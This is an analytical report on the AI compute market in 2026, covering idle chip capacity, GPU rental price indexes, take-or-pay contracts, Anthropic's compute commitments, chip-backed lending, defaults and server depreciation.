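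Companies kept building giant clusters anyway. Microsoft's Fairwater design connects hundreds of thousands of GPUs in a single network that draws 450 megawatts. The Wisconsin site began with a land purchase in mid-2023 and was due for completion in 2026. Amazon built Project Rainier, the New Carlisle site, to train future Claude models. Lockwood attributes these projects mostly to sunk costs and says they were designed to solve "a problem that no longer exists".

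Large pretraining clusters still have uses, in Lockwood's account. A training run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes about three days on 100,000, for roughly the same number of chip-hours, so researchers learn much sooner whether a model has gone wrong. The speedup has a limit, because a very large cluster can process more text per update than the model benefits from. Data from a couple of dozen production runs suggested to Lockwood that developers now prefer to train medium-sized models for hours or days, but the sample is small and may not include the largest AI companies.

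Lockwood gave this account before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their pretraining losses had fallen faster in 2026, and it has looked less convincing since. If Nesov is right about the size of Anthropic's January run, that run would occupy about 585,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days at 30% utilization. Epoch AI estimates that Rainier had around 500,000 at the end of 2025.

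## Is AI compute standing idle?

Clusters built for pretraining can do other work, but they stay busy only if there is demand for it. For most of 2026, cloud companies had more demand than they could meet, and rents for AI chips rose steeply. In late November, some owners began cutting their rents, and a few AI startups were trying to offload rented chips they didn't need. Idle chips were probably still a small share of the world's installed fleet in early December 2026, though outsiders can observe only part of it.

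### What idle can mean

| State of the chip | Evidence that could reveal it | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| In storage or in transit | Chip sales compared with the capacity of known sites | Analysts haven't located every site |
| Installed without power | Permits, grid connections, satellite images of cooling equipment | Images show what a building could use, not what it uses |
| Powered but not rented | Availability at cloud companies, rents, company accounts | Covers only chips that owners offer for rent |
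| Rented but without work | Resale offers, electricity meters, the renter's own records | Renters have little reason to admit it |
| Working at low utilization | Measurements by the software that runs the job | Companies seldom publish them |

A chip working at low utilization isn't idle, but outsiders easily confuse the two, as the reports about xAI's 11% at Colossus 1 show.

Evidence from the best-known AI companies also covers only a minority of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's combined share of the world's AI compute in 2025 at 20% to 30%. All three could be short of chips while some of the other 70% to 80% sat idle.

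### Chips that are not running yet

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that 12 to 16 million of them were in use. The other 20% to 40% were still in transit, in storage or waiting for installation.

When a fleet grows this fast, it is normal for a large share of the chips sold not to be running yet. If total sales grow g-fold a year and a chip takes d years to get from sale to first use, that share is 1 − g^(−d). At the latest growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the share is 8% for a delay of one month, 21% for three months and 38% for six. If total sales reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, a three-month delay leaves about 11 million of them not yet running. This is far more than anyone reports as lacking a tenant, but it results from growth rather than weak demand.

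Chips that have been delivered but can't be plugged in are a more serious problem. In the fall of 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company could end up with chips in inventory because it lacked powered buildings for them. A year later, the worry had spread to the whole industry. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, mentions fears that suppliers will deliver more chips in the coming years than data centers can install and run.

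Electricity use would be a good test of whether chips are idle, but outsiders can rarely see it. An H100 draws up to 700 watts at full load and roughly a tenth of that with no work, so a data center full of idle chips would use noticeably little power. Utilities rarely publish what a single customer uses, and figures for a whole grid mix data centers with homes and factories. Epoch AI's figures for individual sites show the most power the equipment can draw, rather than what it uses. Even a meter reading could mislead, because chips in a badly organized training run can use a lot of power while they wait for one another, and chips that generate text can draw well under their maximum while fully occupied.

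For chips that already have power, the best public evidence comes from the rental market.

### Rents since 2023

The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked H100 rental prices since 2023. Its figures, from *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, are in dollars per chip-hour, and the ranges cover the middle half of prices. On-demand customers pay by the hour without commitment.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
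|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | no figure | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |

The composite fell by more than half in two years. Cheah's *$2 H100s* described the early part of this fall as the bursting of a rental bubble. According to TrendForce, which cites the Financial Times, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle at first kept their rates largely unchanged while smaller competitors cut theirs. Yet the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, and OpenAI's fleet grew 4.5-fold. Falling rents for one type of chip are therefore weak evidence of a glut, since rents should fall when supply grows quickly and newer chips do the same work more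 cheaply.

H100 rents rose between October 2025 and March 2026, although most observers in late 2025 expected them to keep falling as Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that a one-year contract went from $1.70 an hour to $2.35 over that period. It attributes the rise to the spread of AI agents, image and video generation, and new funding for AI companies. A jump in memory prices also limited supply by making servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters.

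Rents rose even for the A100, which dates from 2020. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the chief executive of the price-data company Silicon Data said that on-demand rents for the A100, H100 and B200 had all gone up 15% to 20% since January. Few customers would have paid more for an A100 if better chips had been standing idle.

Blackwell rents climbed fastest. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz reported a price of $4.08 an hour in the spring, up from $2.75 two months earlier. These are the latest figures:

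| Chip | Rent per hour | When | Earlier rent | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | November 28 | $2.89 a week before | Probably Ornn |
| H200 | $6.88 | November 28 | $6.00 a week before | Probably Ornn |
| B200 | $8.92 | Early December | $6.38 three months before | Ornn |
| B200 | $8.24 | Early December | none (new index) | S&P |
| B200 | $6.62 | Early December | $5.52 three months before | SemiAnalysis |
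| B300 | $10.85 | November 28 | $11.51 a week before | Probably Ornn |

The B200 figures come from Сизов. The others come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name its index. The article's B200 price of $9.52 is closest to that of Ornn, a company that compiles prices from actual rental deals.

The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it rents for more than twice as much. Extra memory helps most with generating text, so the premium suggests that renters mainly want chips for inference and reinforcement learning rollouts. The premium may not stay the same size, since the H200's price rose 15% in a single week.

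### Why the indexes disagree

In mid-October 2026, the median advertised rent for an H100 was 29% higher than an index of completed rentals at smaller cloud companies. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour, based on 36 listings from 34 providers, and an index value of $2.74. The description of the index again fits Ornn's.

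The index of completed rentals gives more weight to large deals, while the median counts every listing equally. Suppose one provider rents out 9,000 chips at $2.60, and three others rent out 100 chips each at $3.50, $3.60 and $4.00. The median of their rates is $3.55, but the average price per chip is $2.64. Large customers also negotiate discounts that never appear in a listing.

The length of the commitment makes an even bigger difference. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data center owners earn per megawatt. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million per megawatt a year, while five-year contracts at other companies brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At that ratio, the short contracts pay about $9.50 per chip-hour and the five-year ones $2.30 to $4.45.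 Chip owners seem to have accepted much less per hour in exchange for guaranteed rent, presumably because they didn't expect short-term rents to stay so high. Some of the long contracts may also have been signed before rents rose.

In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Silicon Data's finding that long contracts weren't necessarily cheaper than on-demand rental, because some companies would pay extra to secure chips for the future.

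Posted prices can also fail to reflect a shortage. SemiAnalysis' composite price for the H100 stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October 2025 to March 2026, while on-demand chips sold out and one-year contract prices rose by almost 40%. Cloud companies usually keep an on-demand price fixed for months, so a change in demand first affects how many chips are rented out. SemiAnalysis therefore considers occupancy a better early sign of demand than price. The composite also gives the large clouds more weight. *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market*, a post from a blog for lenders and chip owners, reported that spot rents rose 15% between November 2025 and January 2026, when the composite hardly moved.

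All these indexes get most of their data from smaller cloud companies, and they cover China poorly. When a Chinese data company launched its own index in November, its chief analyst for computing power said that real transaction prices in China are opaque and that sellers don't price on a common basis, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index*. Chips could stand idle in China for a long time without affecting the figures above.

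### What companies say and what they do

In the spring of 2026, both sellers and buyers of compute reported a shortage. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked were completely sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was giving up projects for lack of compute, according to Tunguz. By September, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, SemiAnalysis's review of cloud companies, that "GPU supply has gone to zero."

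Nearly everyone quoted has something to gain. A cloud company that reports a shortage encourages customers to sign quickly, and an AI company that reports one gives its investors a reason to pay for more data centers. SemiAnalysis sells data about the compute market and helps AI labs find chips to rent. Silicon Data has a sister company that brokers compute.

Actions that could lose a company money are more convincing. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three, which it could hardly have done if much of its hardware had been unrented. SemiAnalysis also heard of customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, when the chip was new.

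Anthropic restricted its paying customers' usage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes outages and usage limits, including a cap during peak hours. OpenAI responded to the cap by promising to double its own limits. Anthropic would have had little reason to drive customers to a competitor if it had had spare chips. But the limits also partly reflect a choice by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who feared that buying too much compute could bankrupt the company if demand fell short, and preferred to lose some customers in the short term.

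Axios also reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours. Chips that serve customers during the day can then train models at night, when they would otherwise be underused. This is a small daily example of redeployable compute.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens across the AI industry was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Customers can't use more tokens than the chips produce, so such a gap has to appear as usage limits, delays or higher prices, and all three appeared in 2026. But the estimate predates the summer's price cuts for AI models and the slowdown in token use that followed.

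### The cooling of November

The clearest signs of spare capacity came from SpaceX, which rents out much of the compute xAI built. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, collects the reports. SpaceX cut its asking price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market. Ornn's index for the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October, and those for the H200 and B200 had fallen 16% and about 9% since early November. SemiAnalysis, which benefits from a busy market, told clients it saw signs of a broader cooldown.

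Around the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". A few days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that startups had rented more than they needed. According to a summary of that report, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), developers had signed long contracts to get scarce chips and kept paying while the servers sat idle between training runs. One startup was reselling compute even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month. These chips have power but no work, which is the kind of idleness that matters most for an overhang, but a rental index would have counted them as occupied.

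Export controls explain part of the change. According to Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, new US rules block Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and Nvidia set its cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers. The chief executive of General Compute, a small cloud company, guessed that about one gigawatt of capacity might return to the market, which he thought was too little to cause a glut. Ornn's head of markets called the effect on on-demand rents a one-time dip, and Silicon Data's head of research saw no effect on demand.

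A similar dip in June was brief. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) reported that Ornn's B200 price had fallen from a record $6.11 on May 30, and that traders on the betting site Kalshi doubted it would return to that peak. By early December the price was 46% above that record. But supply will be more plentiful this time. JPMorgan expected shipments of AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

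### The sceptics' case

Sceptics don't dispute that the chips were busy in 2026. They argue that customers pay less for the chips' output than it costs to produce, so demand will last only as long as investors cover the difference.

Their best evidence is that chip rents have risen while token prices have fallen. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that the industry's costs are increasingly "underwater". According to Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A company that rented B200s at the going rate, and whose token prices fell as much as Anthropic's, would need to sell 2.9 times as many tokens per chip-hour to cover the same share of its rent.

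Cheaper tokens might still bring in more money if customers bought enough of them. Phillips reports that use has surged but spending growth has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, says the businesses that use AI most are slowing their spending the most, because a fairly cheap model now does much of their work. Сизов adds that growth in token use has also slowed.

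The psychologist Gary Marcus expects the AI industry to end up resembling the airline industry. He argues that companies selling nearly identical models will compete away their profits while paying for expensive hardware, and that more efficient models could make much of that hardware unnecessary (recounted in Ma 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*).

Anthropic's accounts are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this argument. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was more than five times what it spent on compute to serve customers, so it wasn't selling tokens below the cost of the compute that produced them. But its prices have fallen a lot since then, and other companies may be doing worse, since Anthropic is the most successful in the business.

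The argument is stronger for research compute. Most of Anthropic's compute bill pays for R&D, which earns nothing until it leads to a better product, and startups with little revenue depend on investors for all of their compute. SemiAnalysis itself listed fundraising by AI companies among the causes of the shortage. If investors withdrew, labs would probably cut research chips before the ones that serve paying customers. Research chips are also the easiest to move to a new training method, so a funding crisis could idle the chips that would contribute most to an overhang.

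### How much is idle

The reported surplus is a small share of installed AI compute. At Colossus 2's ratio of about 1.6 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, the gigawatt that may return from Chinese customers is about 4% of the roughly 41 million H100-equivalents likely to be running at the end of 2026. That estimate is probably too high, because older chips do less calculation per watt and new tenants will already have taken some of the capacity. The 50,000 H200s are about 0.1% of the total, and Anthropic's lease on them hasn't ended yet. Nobody has counted the chips that startups are trying to resell.

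A reasonable guess is therefore that a few percent of chips are powered but have no work, and that perhaps another fifth of all chips sold are not yet in service. The first figure could be badly wrong for chips that large technology companies own and use themselves, because rental prices and resale offers don't show whether those chips are busy.

A further fall in rents wouldn't by itself show that more chips were idle. An owner gains by renting out a chip at any price above its running costs, so rents can fall a long way before many chips sit idle. Better signs of idle chips would be on-demand chips that stay available at several providers for weeks, more resale by companies that aren't short of money, and old clusters that stay unrented when their leases end. SpaceX's H200s will be an early test. If they are still unrented in the spring of 2027 at $5 an hour or less, the surplus will be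 much harder to explain as a brief effect of export rules.

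## How do compute contracts and chip-backed loans discourage idle capacity?

The startups with idle servers in late 2026 still had to pay for them, because they had reserved the chips under take-or-pay contracts, which require a minimum payment whether or not the customer uses the capacity. This gives customers a strong reason to find work for their chips, and owners who borrowed to buy chips have a strong reason to find customers. Contracts and loans can't create demand, and some owners may go bankrupt if demand disappears. But a default would more often transfer control of the chips than stop them from running.

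### How a take-or-pay contract works

A customer reserves a number of chips for a fixed term, often before the data center is finished. Payments usually begin when the supplier hands over the capacity, so the supplier loses rent if it is late. From then on the customer owes a minimum payment, even if it uses less capacity than that payment covers. The minimum may apply to each month or year, or to the whole term, in which case the customer can make up for a slow year later. The contract also specifies when either side may leave early and whether the customer may sublet chips it doesn't need.

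Suppose a company has reserved 10,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour, or $263 million a year. (These prices are invented.) Running a job costs it another $0.10 per chip-hour for staff and data. Demand for its product then falls, and the best job it has left is worth only $1 per chip-hour.

| What the company does with a chip for an hour | Value or income | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it idle | $0 | $3.00 | −$3.00 |
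| Runs the $1 job | $1.00 | $3.10 | −$2.10 |
| Sublets it for $2 | $2.00 | $3.00 | −$1.00 |

The company would not rent a chip at $3 for a job worth $1. But once it has to pay the $3 anyway, it should run any job worth more than the extra $0.10 it costs to run. If the company can sublet the chip for $2, that threshold rises to $2.10, because it gives up the $2 when it uses the chip.

The chip's owner faces a similar choice when a contract ends. If loan payments come to $2 per chip-hour, and power and staff to $0.50, an owner who switches the chip off loses $2 an hour. Renting it out for $1 reduces the loss to $1.50. Any rent above $0.50 is better than none, though an owner may leave the chip idle for a few weeks rather than accept a low price for three years.

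Some chips will still sit idle because finding a tenant takes time, and the gap between two training runs may be too short to sublet. The contract also doesn't keep chips busy before its start date.

Take-or-pay contracts make an overhang easier to use because they fill chips with work that wouldn't otherwise be worth paying for, and the customer can drop that work at little cost. If the company in the example found a promising new training method, it could cancel the $1 job and give up only $0.90 per chip-hour. It wouldn't need the owner's permission unless the contract restricted what it could run.

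### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

Anthropic's prospectus and its amendments describe such contracts in unusual detail. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put the company's total commitments at up to $750 billion, and Downing put its chip and cloud contracts at $800 billion. The November 10 amendment gives $900.9 billion, most of it for computing, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

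Anthropic could avoid some of these payments but not others. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, sets out the terms in the October filing:

| Supplier | Amount | Until | How Anthropic could pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Leave if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Leave if Amazon does the same |
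| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Leave if Microsoft does the same, or cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google and others, for more TPU capacity | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery, pricing and deployment conditions |

A week later, an amendment raised the Google minimum to $121.3 billion, bringing the three minimums to $276.2 billion, or about 31% of the November total. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. A supplier that stops building therefore can't collect rent on the capacity it hasn't delivered.

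The SpaceXAI agreements are much easier to leave. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the earliest possible exits are in early April and at the end of May 2027. Even if Anthropic paid the full $3.1 billion a month for both from December 2026 through May 2027, it would owe less than $19 billion, under a sixth of the headline figure. SpaceX can leave on the same terms. Elon Musk wrote of the original deal that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." An owner that expects to need its chips for a new model has good reason to want such a clause. Google, Amazon and Microsoft presumably can't leave their agreements for years.

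Contract minimums matter only when a customer would otherwise buy less. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was buying expensive short-term compute on top of its long contracts, so it evidently had plenty of work for its chips. If a pretraining stall also hurt sales, Anthropic would still have to pay for much of its capacity, and the cheapest response would be to move chips to research.

It could do so only while it had money. Most of Anthropic's customers can cut their spending with little or no notice, and in June they had firmly committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due over the year. Anthropic also has a large reserve from selling shares,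 and its revenue has been growing very fast. Dario Amodei has said the company plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers would lend it money or buy more shares, but this funding could be unavailable when Anthropic most needed it. Google has offered up to $20 billion in further financing and can defer the part tied to revenue targets. Amazon's additional $15 billion becomes available as Anthropic reaches compute-capacity milestones.

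The terms of OpenAI's contracts are harder to establish. Their headline values in 2025 were about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22.4 billion with CoreWeave. These totals don't show how much OpenAI would owe for chips it didn't use, or when it could end the contracts. A headline value can also be far larger than the firm obligation, as in OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom.

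### How a chip-backed loan works

A long contract also helps the supplier borrow. The lender looks at the customer's promised payments and takes the chips as collateral, which it can seize if the payments stop.

The borrower is often a special-purpose company set up for one deal. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such company, AI XPV Platform, which is buying more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and leasing them to Anthropic for five years. Investors led by Apollo have committed $34.5 billion, which seems to cover nearly the full price of the chips. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the collateral. Anthropic's lease payments then repay the debt.

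Two senior groups of lenders provide $6 billion and $24 billion, and a junior group provides $4.5 billion. The senior lenders have first claim on repayment, and Broadcom has promised to cover most of the senior lenders' losses. The larger senior group therefore accepts 5.75% interest, while the junior group earns 8.5%.

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The table shows how a sale would divide the losses if the whole $34.5 billion were outstanding. The actual debt should always be smaller, because Anthropic starts paying before the last racks arrive.

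| Racks sell for | Senior lenders get from the sale | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $30 billion | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $4.5 billion |

Broadcom's payments are reportedly capped at $29 billion, so the senior lenders would lose money only if the racks were almost worthless. Broadcom has also given Anthropic a $42 billion credit line for its chip rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. At 9% compounded annually, $1 billion of rent deferred for five years would grow to $1.54 billion. The credit line makes a missed payment less likely in the short run but increases what Broadcom could lose later.

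Chip companies accept these risks because the loans help them sell chips. Nvidia has guaranteed financing for smaller cloud companies in return for a share of their revenue, according to *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* (Chen, 2026). *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) reports that in August Nvidia also reached preliminary agreements with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion over time.

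CoreWeave is a more exposed borrower. It signs up a customer with good credit, borrows against the contract and the chips, and repays the loan from the rent. Huxiu's *芯片的大买主们，快没钱了？* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave brought in $679 million in cash from its business and spent $6.4 billion on equipment and property, so it had to find most of the money elsewhere. Net interest took a quarter of its revenue. CoreWeave says most of its debt is backed by long contracts that will bring in enough to repay it even if no customer renews. It had $104 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of June. These contracts protect it well against falling rents, but not against a large customer being unable to pay.

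An owner with chip-backed loans needs money for its next payment, so it is less able than a company with large reserves to leave chips unrented until prices recover. The debt doesn't change the lowest rent worth accepting, since an owner without debt would also rather earn $1 than nothing. Lenders also prefer chips that already have a customer, which discourages owners from buying chips on speculation.

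### Lenders became more cautious in late 2026

By October, some banks and asset managers wanted more protection than Nvidia's financing plans had originally offered. They wanted to know whether customers would still be paying in a few years and what the chips would sell for after a default. Investors also sold CoreWeave's bonds, and the yield on a batch issued in June rose from 9.7% to about 15% by mid-October. At that rate, each new $1 billion of debt would cost CoreWeave about $53 million more a year in interest than at June's yield.

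Musk said in late October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies without large revenues outside AI data centers, and predicted that most of the 200 or so small AI cloud companies would fail or merge. SpaceX competes with those companies for tenants, so Musk isn't neutral. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who sells them chips, agreed that they lacked money but thought the problem was solvable.

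In November, banks were tightening terms even for safer borrowers whose repayment was guaranteed by a large technology company, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026). *Banks are getting nervous about lending to data center operators* (Mark, 2026) reports that lenders were also checking construction deadlines and whether customers could exit their contracts. Some lenders added conditions about US chip-export controls, as Citi and JPMorgan did in a loan for Bridge Data Centres, a company owned by the investment firm Bain (Dina, 2026, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*).

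Borrowers with strong customers could still get loans. Nebius, another cloud company, obtained a $3.5 billion credit line based on more than $40 billion in long-term contracts. Epoch AI had argued in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the compute of leading AI companies. The autumn's events don't refute this for Anthropic, which has backing from Google and Broadcom, but it looks too optimistic for smaller cloud companies.

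Tighter lending mostly affects chips that nobody has bought yet. Suppose a company has $10 billion of its own to invest. It can buy $50 billion worth of chips if lenders cover 80% of the cost, but only $20 billion worth if they cover 50%. The chips it already owns keep running in both cases, so tighter lending during a pretraining stall would slow the growth of an overhang without removing what was already there.

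The Bank of England is concerned about what would happen if many borrowers got into trouble together. Its *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) noted that AI debt usually ran for more than ten years. Most of it had paid for buildings, which can also become outdated if they can't support newer chips. The Bank expected borrowing for the chips themselves to grow considerably, but thought their short and uncertain lives might put off lenders.

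By November, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread. It estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue over $305 billion in AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from highly rated companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank put those companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this figure includes debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and isn't a forecast of losses.

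"Circular" is the most relevant of the Bank's three words if pretraining stalls. Broadcom and Google both sell the equipment that Anthropic uses, and they would have to pay if Anthropic or its data center partner couldn't. A fall in demand for AI would reduce their sales just as their guarantees came due.

### What happens to the chips in a default

When a borrower stops paying, lenders want income from the collateral, and chips earn nothing while they are off. A $5 billion loan to xAI in June 2025 allowed the lenders to take over its Colossus cluster if xAI defaulted and rent it to other AI companies until they had their money back (McNulty, 2026, *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*).

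By a rough calculation, AI XPV Platform's income could fall a long way before anyone would gain by switching off the chips. Repaying $34.5 billion at 6% interest in five equal annual payments would cost about $8.2 billion a year. Electricity for one gigawatt, at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, costs about $0.7 billion a year. Staff, repairs and rent for the building would add to the running costs, but a new owner who bought the racks cheaply could run them at a profit on a small part of what Anthropic had agreed to pay.

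A change of owner can still interrupt the work. McNulty argues that a cluster's value depends on the team that knows its quirks, and lenders can't seize the team. About 9% of data center GPUs fail each year, so a cluster of 200,000 loses nearly 50 a day and would steadily shrink if nobody replaced them. A court might also take months to decide who controls the cluster, and until then customers would be slow to move important work onto it.

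Broadcom's right to take over Anthropic's lease should shorten an interruption, because the racks could stay in place with the same operators. Google has a similar role in the data centers that Fluidstack is renting for Anthropic. At Lake Mariner in New York, Google can pay missed rent and take over Fluidstack's lease, and it could then use the building for its own AI work.

If only one company failed, as might happen in a relative stall, its chips would probably find new users within months. Colossus 1 is an encouraging example, although its owner was solvent and Anthropic badly needed compute. In a general stall, many clusters would come up for sale together and few companies would want them. Rents for the oldest and least efficient chips might then fall below running costs, and their owners would switch them off. Anyone who later found a better training method could buy or rent these idle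 chips very cheaply, but restarting a large cluster whose operators had left would take longer than moving a working one to a new job.

### Sites that nobody has finished

A half-built data center is a greater risk to its lenders than a working one, because it can't earn rent. Investors have lent about $15.2 billion for the five sites, totaling 1.43 gigawatts, that Fluidstack is due to rent for Anthropic. At Lake Mariner, Google's guarantee of each lease takes effect only when that lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on the developer, TeraWulf, which has promised to pay for finishing the buildings. Epoch AI thinks possible delays are one reason the lenders charge 7.75% interest despite Google's support.

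A new owner would decide whether to finish a site based on the remaining cost. If a $10 billion project stops with $4 billion left to pay, a buyer should finish it as long as the completed building would be worth more than $4 billion, even though the first investors may lose nearly everything. A site with only a power agreement and some foundations still needs almost all of its spending, so it would probably stay empty in a slump.

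The chips for such a site are easier to salvage than the building, and they cost more. The five sites borrowed about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, while AI XPV Platform is borrowing $34.5 billion for slightly over a gigawatt of TPUs. If the racks have already arrived, lenders can move them to another building with power and suitable cooling, but if no such building has room, the chips will stay in storage until someone finishes another.

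## How long does installed AI compute keep its value?

Chips lose value in storage, and they lose it while they work too. An owner that keeps its fleet through a stall, or a lender that has just seized one, needs to know how long the chips will be worth running. People who disagree about the life of a chip are often talking about different lifetimes:

| Lifetime | What ends it | Rough length for AI chips |
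|---|---|---|
| In the accounts | The owner has recorded the whole cost as an expense | 5 to 6 years |
| Until failure | A fault that a restart can't clear | More than 6 years for nearly all chips |
| Worth running | Rent falls below running cost, or a newer chip could earn more from the same power | 7 to 9 years for the last chips of some older types |
| Useful in the largest training runs | Newer chips supply nearly all the compute | About 3 years while fleets grow 2.6-fold a year |

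A chip's book value matters least for an overhang, because the owner can use a working chip for a new training method even if its book value is zero. But how a company accounts for its chips affects the profits that investors see, and so how easily it can raise money for more chips.

### What the accounts assume

A company that buys AI servers pays for them up front but spreads the cost over their useful life in its accounts. Most large buyers use straight-line depreciation, which records the same expense each year. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the example of $1 billion of servers, which adds an annual expense of $167 million if spread over six years or $333 million if spread over three. If the servers bring in $400 million a year after running costs, the company reports an annual profit of $233 million with a six-year life and $67 million with a three-year life.

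Companies apply a new estimate only to future years. Suppose this company uses a six-year life for two years and then decides that three was right. It has one year left to write off the remaining $667 million, so its yearly expense quadruples.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | Five to six years in 2024, then some equipment back to five in 2025 |
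| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | Four to six years in July 2022 |
| Alphabet (Google) | Generally 6 years | None in its 2025 report |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Most equipment to 5.5 years in 2025 |
| Oracle | 6 years | None given in its 2026 note |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Five to six years in 2023 |

Most of these figures come from Sean. Oracle's comes from the *Property, Plant and Equipment* note to its accounts for the year to May 2026, and the date of Microsoft's change comes from Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. None of the companies Sean covers lists GPUs separately from other servers.

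On January 1, 2025, Amazon shortened its estimates of the useful life of some equipment because of the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimates. Amazon's change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year. Meta's change reduced its depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion.

### Burry's charge

In late 2025 Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, accused the largest cloud companies of inflating their profits by assuming that their chips last longer than they really do. He called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

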